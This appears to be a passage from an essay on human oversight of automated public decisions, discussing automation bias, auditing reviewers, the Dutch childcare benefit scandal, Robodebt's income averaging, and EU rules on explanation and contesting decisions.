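An official can be penalized for refusing even if no one threatens her. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a ten-minute form, each refusal makes it harder for her to meet a daily target. An office may reasonably ask her to explain why she overruled a reliable system, as Kempt and colleagues ask of doctors. But it should allow time for this in her target, and should sometimes ask her to justify an approval too. Blame can also discourage refusal. If managers investigate only the harm that follows a refusal, approving is always the safer choice for her, even when it is worse for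 the claimant.

### How an auditor could tell

Even when all five conditions hold, a bored official may approve everything. An auditor therefore has to examine how reviewers behave as well as the options open to them.

| Condition | What an auditor could examine | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long each file stayed open before approval | Officials approve long files in seconds |
| Relevant information | What the screen shows, and whether reviewers can say why a claim got its flag | They can repeat the score but not the grounds |
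| Competence | Their answers on test cases, with and without the suggestion | They do well only when the suggestion is right |
| Power to refuse | What happened after each refusal | Supervisors or the software restored the suggestion |
| No penalty | Targets, extra paperwork and appraisals of staff who refuse often | Refusing costs them time, pay or standing |

Refusals are easy to count, but the count means little without the system's error rate. If the system errs in 2% of cases, 10,000 suggestions will contain about 200 errors, and reviewers who refused nothing caught none of them. If the system is almost perfect, careful reviewers might also refuse nothing. A high count isn't reassuring either, because refusals can be wrong. The official in the benefits example overrules about six suggestions in 200, and four of those refusals are mistakes.

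The auditor can test reviewers more directly by adding a few wrong suggestions to the queue, as researchers did in the trials with physicians, and removing them before they can affect anyone. Somebody who catches half of all errors would have only a 1 in 32 chance of missing five planted ones, so a handful is enough to expose an official who approves everything. Finding out whether a reviewer catches 50% or 60% of errors would take several hundred planted errors. The auditor should also plant correct suggestions that look odd, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting whatever seems unusual.

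Lumbroso proposes a test that uses the written record. He designed it for people who supervise AI agents writing software, but it fits officials just as well. Every consequential choice should be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. An official could meet this standard by writing "Refused because the childminder's registration ended in March; a renewal would change this", but "Approved after review" would not be enough. A second official should be able to predict from the refusal note what the first would do if the renewal turned up, and the auditor can then test that prediction by adding a renewal to a copy of the file.

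Lumbroso acknowledges that people can make up such conditions afterwards. But somebody can check an invented condition and find that it fails, which is not possible with a bare approval. He also allows that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. Writing a condition for each of 300 claims a day would take time the official needs to read them, so an office would do better to ask for conditions only on refusals, doubtful claims and a random sample of the rest.

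### What Dutch officials knew about a flag

Officials at the Dutch tax authority reviewed its system's output, but their review failed to protect families. From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked the high-risk ones by hand. Amnesty International (2021) reports in *Xenophobic Machines* that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

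An official in that position knew only that something about the family was supposed to be suspicious. She couldn't see that the score rested partly on a foreign passport, so she couldn't discount it for that reason. She could search the file until she found a fault, and many files contain one. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution would then have seemed to confirm the flag. For years the tax authority interpreted the law so strictly that a small fault could cost parents the whole year's benefit, and tens of thousands of families got into serious trouble. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Later that year the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of data about nationality.

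Much of the damage came from the strict interpretation of the law rather than the model, and investigators also pursued all the parents who used particular childcare agencies. Better-informed reviewers could not have prevented that. A reviewer who shared the prejudice might also have seen "not Dutch" on her screen and thought it a sensible reason, so an audit of the model was needed as well as a better screen. Entering the same application twice, once with a Dutch applicant and once with a foreign one, would have revealed the effect of nationality, just as changing the names on résumés revealed bias in hiring models.

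### What the law counts as a decision

Under European law, some protections depend on whether a person really decides. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

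Under the EU data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having someone sign them, although a literal reading of the word would allow it. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover three of the five conditions fairly directly, and an official with 96 seconds per claim could hardly consider all the data.

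In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. Otherwise, the applicant would have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the agency would say that it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

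Under the judgment, what people do with an output matters more than its label. If staff nearly always follow an "admit" output, calling it a reference suggestion in the vendor's contract may not help. "Draws strongly" is still vague. A bank could agree with 97% of the scores because it copies them, or because its own careful assessment usually gives the same result. An auditor could tell which by checking what the bank decided when an applicant's other evidence pointed clearly against the score. The Dutch flag would be a harder case than SCHUFA's score, because it led to a check and not directly to a refusal. But if an office stops a family's payments during the check, the flag has already had a serious effect.

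Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness alone may not prevent this bias, which affected both the physicians in Pakistan, who had 20 hours of training, and Skitka's students, who knew that their aid made mistakes.

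These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law has delayed them for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as assessing benefit claims or creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

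Under Article 26, the organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time or protection from penalties. A benefits office could therefore train its officials, give them a button for overriding the system and still expect them to process 300 claims a day, unless a court decides that "support" includes enough time to read the claims.

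## Why should a decision stay open to revision, and who must be able to reopen it?

Even officials who have time to read every claim will refuse some families who qualify for benefits, and so will a well-tested system. Those mistakes can be corrected only if somebody can reopen the decisions. A decision, or the rule behind it, is revisable if someone with authority can reopen and correct it. A decision is contestable if the person it affects can, in practice, challenge it and get it reconsidered. If a manager at a benefits office can reverse any refusal but no claimant can reach her, the refusals are revisable but not contestable.

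### Three arguments for keeping decisions open

Doctors, tribunals and models all make mistakes, and an institution can correct only the mistakes that somebody is able to find and reverse. That doesn't justify reopening every decision, because reviewers also overturn some good ones. Challenges from the people affected help reviewers choose which decisions to reopen, because errors are more common among challenged decisions. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims and 50 of the refusals are wrong. If half of the wrongly refused claimants complain, and 5% of the others do, the office receives about 73 complaints, of which 25 are justified. A reviewer who picked 73 refusals at random would find about four errors. But the other 25 wrongly refused claimants don't complain, and hardly anyone complains of being overpaid, so the office also has to check a sample of decisions itself.

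A second argument is that institutions owe people reasons and a hearing, even when the decision is right. The 82-year-old man whom the hospital rightly admitted still wanted to know why he couldn't go home. If a system never made mistakes, he might still deserve an explanation, but a hearing could not improve the outcome. The right to reasons supports a right to revision because the reasons may be bad, and the person affected is often well placed to show it. The man may know, for instance, that his breathlessness began when he changed tablets. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, an article on medical AI, argues that patients should be "fellow workers" in interpreting a system's output, not just people whose preferences the doctor takes into account.

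Facts and values also change after a decision. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, describe a field in which databases classify the same genetic variant inconsistently and the evidence keeps developing. A laboratory that calls a woman's variant "uncertain" may learn two years later that the variant is dangerous, and it can warn her only if it kept a record. Laws change too. The legal scholar Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, discusses an Australian system that automatically cancelled unemployment payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also reported on this system in 2025, under the subtitle *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*. From April 2022 the system did not match the law, but the department paused the cancellations only much later.

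A later change is a better reason to revise a rule than to reopen every decision made under it. If an office adopts a more generous standard for payments in July, the people it refused in May still had no right to the money under the old standard. They have a much stronger claim if the office discovers that the old standard was unlawful.

### Why one careful person is not enough

The doctor can examine the man again at midnight and cancel her order, but she can't change the 50% threshold, and she goes home in the morning. She may also be the last person to notice her mistake. She sees one patient at a time, so she is unlikely to discover that the model does badly with young adults, which becomes clear only when somebody compares hundreds of cases. Giving her more power would not solve this. If one official could reopen any decision she liked, without a record or procedure, claimants who knew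 her would do better than those who didn't.

Keeping decisions open therefore requires people in different positions to each do part of the work, and others to take over when they leave. In Australia, tribunal members ruled against the same government scheme about 210 times, but the scheme continued even though each member had done the job properly.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of social security going back to the financial year 2010–11. A later government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that supplied much of the evidence about what went wrong.

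Robodebt used simple automation, not machine learning. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* states that it wasn't an AI system. Carney thinks even calling it automated decision-making is a stretch, because the government mostly took an existing comparison of tax and benefit records and withdrew the staff who used to investigate the results. Anyone could have followed the arithmetic, but the government kept the details of the method secret.

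A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied a figure for the year. The system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. Suppose a student receives a benefit from July to December, earns nothing and correctly reports nothing. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. By the end of the tax year in June she has earned A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system therefore counts A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she appears to owe A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

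The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed the scheme's data for the inquiry. He wrote in Austaxpolicy that the method assumed people earned steadily all year, which was unlikely for those without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* quotes him as saying that he had warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

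Once the system had produced a debt, the recipient had to disprove it. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, this often meant finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself. A lawyer interviewed in the Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* explained that the agency legally had to be satisfied that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight before claiming money back, and that an annual average can't show this.

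The mismatch gave officials reason to ask questions. Treating it as proof made it possible to raise 20,000 debts a week, about as many as staff had previously raised in a year. The total reached 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

### What a revisable practice needs

The first requirement is a record of the suggestion and what the decider did with it. The Australian department did not label Robodebt cases, so staff had to search files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings to find the cases that had reached the tribunal. The job was too big for the earlier, internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people tried to challenge a debt and gave up. A useful record for the doctor's patient would include the 71%, the threshold, the doctor's reason for agreeing or disagreeing, and the version of the model, without which a later reviewer might test the wrong software.

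The person affected also has to know there is something to challenge. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017. Notice should come before the consequence wherever possible, and it should identify the data behind the decision and explain how to object. The Royal Commission recommended that departmental websites disclose automated decision-making and explain it in plain language, and that independent experts have access to the rules and algorithms. A website helps advocates and journalists, but a claimant with no reason to suspect automation is unlikely to look there. An amendment to Australia's Privacy Act, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, requires organisations to disclose automated decision-making in their privacy policies. On Carney's reading,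 this disclosure might reveal that a system exists but not how it works.

People also need a way to challenge decisions that they can actually use. Australia had a free and informal tribunal for social security cases, but Carney calculates that only about one Robodebt decision in 2,000 reached it. Claimants first had to go through two internal reviews, one of which the law did not require. The department also delayed or refused to issue the formal "decision" that would have let them appeal. A slow process can deter people from challenging a decision, especially if they have to pay in the meantime. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the agency not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows the agency to do so.

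Whoever hears the challenge should be independent of the first decision. The doctor shouldn't be the only judge of a complaint about her own order, and a second model trained on the same data isn't an independent check. Legal independence may not be enough. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had strong powers to investigate Robodebt, but the inquiry found that the office had a culture of "keeping in with government". The office didn't use those powers and kept its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports.

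Anyone who reviews a decision needs the power to change it. Australia now uses software called the Integrated Assessment Tool to set how much home care an older person receives. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, that the tool often underestimates people's needs and that assessors are not allowed to correct its results. An assessor could therefore visit a woman who cannot wash herself, see that the tool's result is wrong, and be unable to change it.

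Finally, what reviewers learn has to reach someone who can change the system or the rule. This was Robodebt's worst failure. If one case in 2,000 reached the tribunal, that was still about 400 cases, easily enough to reveal a fault in the basic arithmetic. The tribunal pointed out the fault about 210 times, but it heard these cases in private and didn't publish its reasons. The government never appealed, because an appeal would have led to a public ruling that it might have had to apply to everyone. It corrected the debts of people who won and kept sending the same kind of demand to others.

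Since 2024, a new tribunal has been able to publish important rulings and refer systemic problems to ministers and an advisory council. The department then has three months to report what it has done. At Robodebt's pace, the system would raise another 260,000 debts in that time. Fast systems therefore need somebody with the power to pause them while others investigate.

### How long correction took, and who answered

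Some people had won at the tribunal by February 2017. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court declared such a debt unlawful. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government agreed to settle a class action and cancelled the debts in 2020. The court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, eleven years after the scheme began. Carney puts the total cost of repayments, cancelled debts and settlements at A$2.4 billion.

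It is harder to say who was held accountable for the scheme. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, written under their political opponents, placed "ultimate responsibility" on ministers of the former government. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported in 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department in 2015 while it was preparing the proposal for cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister and later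 became prime minister. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission found that he didn't realise the advice was misleading because of failings in the departments.

Robodebt eventually had almost every element of Bovens's model of accountability, including forums that questioned and judged the actors. But taxpayers bore most of the financial consequences, and individuals were judged too late to protect anyone from the scheme.

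### Accountability that is more than paperwork

While Robodebt was running, Australia had internal reviews, a tribunal, an ombudsman and parliamentary committees, and each could produce documents showing that it had done something.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill described this kind of failure in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. She argued that targets and audits often lead professionals to serve the measure instead of the purpose of their work, such as when hospitals focus on waiting lists even though other medical problems matter more. She proposed "intelligent accountability". Institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves in ways that suit their work, and they would give a substantive account of that work to independent people with the time and experience to judge it.

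The Australian department allows itself 49 days for an internal review, but a benefits office could meet that target every time while confirming the same wrong debt. A reviewer would learn more by taking twenty disputed debts, asking how the office calculated each one, and finding out whether it had changed anything after losing a case. This might produce less paper than the monthly statistics, but it would have exposed the averaging within a day or two.

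O'Neill's proposal relies heavily on good judgement and honest reporting. A department that deliberately misleads an ombudsman can abuse the freedom O'Neill would give it, so the outsiders need the original files as well as the department's account of them. They also need to hear from the people doing the work. The Royal Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* makes a similar proposal for hospitals, where clinicians' judgements about a system's output would continually feed back into the system. A doctor's note that the system was "wrong again for a patient in her twenties" helps only if somebody reads it alongside similar notes and can act on them.

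### Does finality matter more?

People need to be able to rely on decisions. A family can't sign a lease if the office may take back its benefit at any time, and a party who loses shouldn't be able to demand hearings until she wins. Finality is especially valuable to the weaker side. Robodebt reopened decisions, some of them many years old, after recipients had spent the money and thrown away their payslips.

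It should usually be easier for the person affected to reopen a decision than for the institution, at least when that person acted honestly. The Royal Commission recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering social security debts. Time limits are also reasonable for ordinary challenges by claimants, with an exception for people who couldn't have known about the fault. An institution can also ask for new evidence, or a sign that the first process was defective, before it reviews the decision.

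A final decision deserves protection only if the people who made it were in a position to judge fairly. When the anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate the six referrals, its statement in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* cited the risk of inconsistent outcomes and the oppression of investigating the same people repeatedly. Those concerns are serious, but Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that an inspector later found the refusal flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The commission then investigated and made its two findings of corruption.

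### Is software easier to correct?

In one respect, software is much easier to correct than an institution. An engineer can change a rule once, rerun every past case and list the people whose result would differ. Persuading a thousand officials to abandon a habit may take years, and nobody can rerun their past judgements. This is a good argument for automating some decisions, and for keeping the records that make a rerun possible.

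But the engineer needs somebody to order the change and pay for it. The British government refused to alter Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age, after adverse findings about how the system handled people's paydays. Carney reports that the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much. In Robodebt, staff could have stopped the averaging as soon as someone in charge told them to. Models that learn from data are harder to correct, because retraining one to fix its errors with young adults may change its output for everyone else. The hospital would then have to test it again.

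### When nobody can undo the decision

A surgeon can't put back a healthy organ after removing it, and no appeal can help a man who died at home after the hospital discharged him. The decision about the patient can no longer be revised in such cases, but some of what surrounds it still can be.

| Decision | What nobody can undo | What stays open afterwards | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
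| Removing a growth that may be harmless | The operation | Further treatment, compensation, the model's use for the next patient | The patient's informed consent and an independent reading of the scan |
| Sending a breathless man home | Harm he suffers before anyone sees him | The threshold, and the rules for discharging people who live alone | Which symptoms should bring him back, and who will ring him in the morning |
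| Stopping a family's benefit | Months without rent money, and perhaps the loss of a home | The entitlement, back payments and the rule | Whether payments continue while the family objects |

The less an institution can repair after acting on a decision, the more of the review has to happen beforehand. A hearing after an operation can establish what went wrong, but a patient's objection or a second opinion is useful only before it.

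When the evidence is doubtful, the sensible choice is often the one that keeps other options open. The doctor could keep the man under observation overnight and decide again in the morning. But waiting can also do permanent harm, as it might for the premature baby at risk of sepsis, so the doctor has to compare how much she could repair after each possible mistake.

### Legal rights to an explanation and a challenge

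European law already gives people some of what they need to reopen a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its result. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the court had to settle what that meant.

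It held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The agency might instead tell her to what extent the result would have been different if her personal data had been different. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

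The court connected the explanation with the right to contest an automated decision, since people can hardly challenge reasons they don't know. An explanation of what would have changed the result lets the customer check whether the agency had the right income or address, but it is less useful for challenging the rule. If she learns that a different postcode would have got her the contract, she still has to find someone who can decide whether postcodes should count.

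That right covers decisions that fall under the rules on automated decision-making, so an institution may avoid it when an official really does decide. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends further, to decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system for one of the uses listed in the Act, such as assessing benefit claims. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't give her a right to have the decision changed, so she must rely on other law for that. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, which is the case for much medical software.

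Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the law that postponed the high-risk duties doesn't appear to postpone it. But that law does delay the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The right may therefore take effect before anyone can rely on it with confidence. In the meantime, if an official refuses a claim because of a score, the claimant may have to argue, as in the SCHUFA case, that the score was really the decision.
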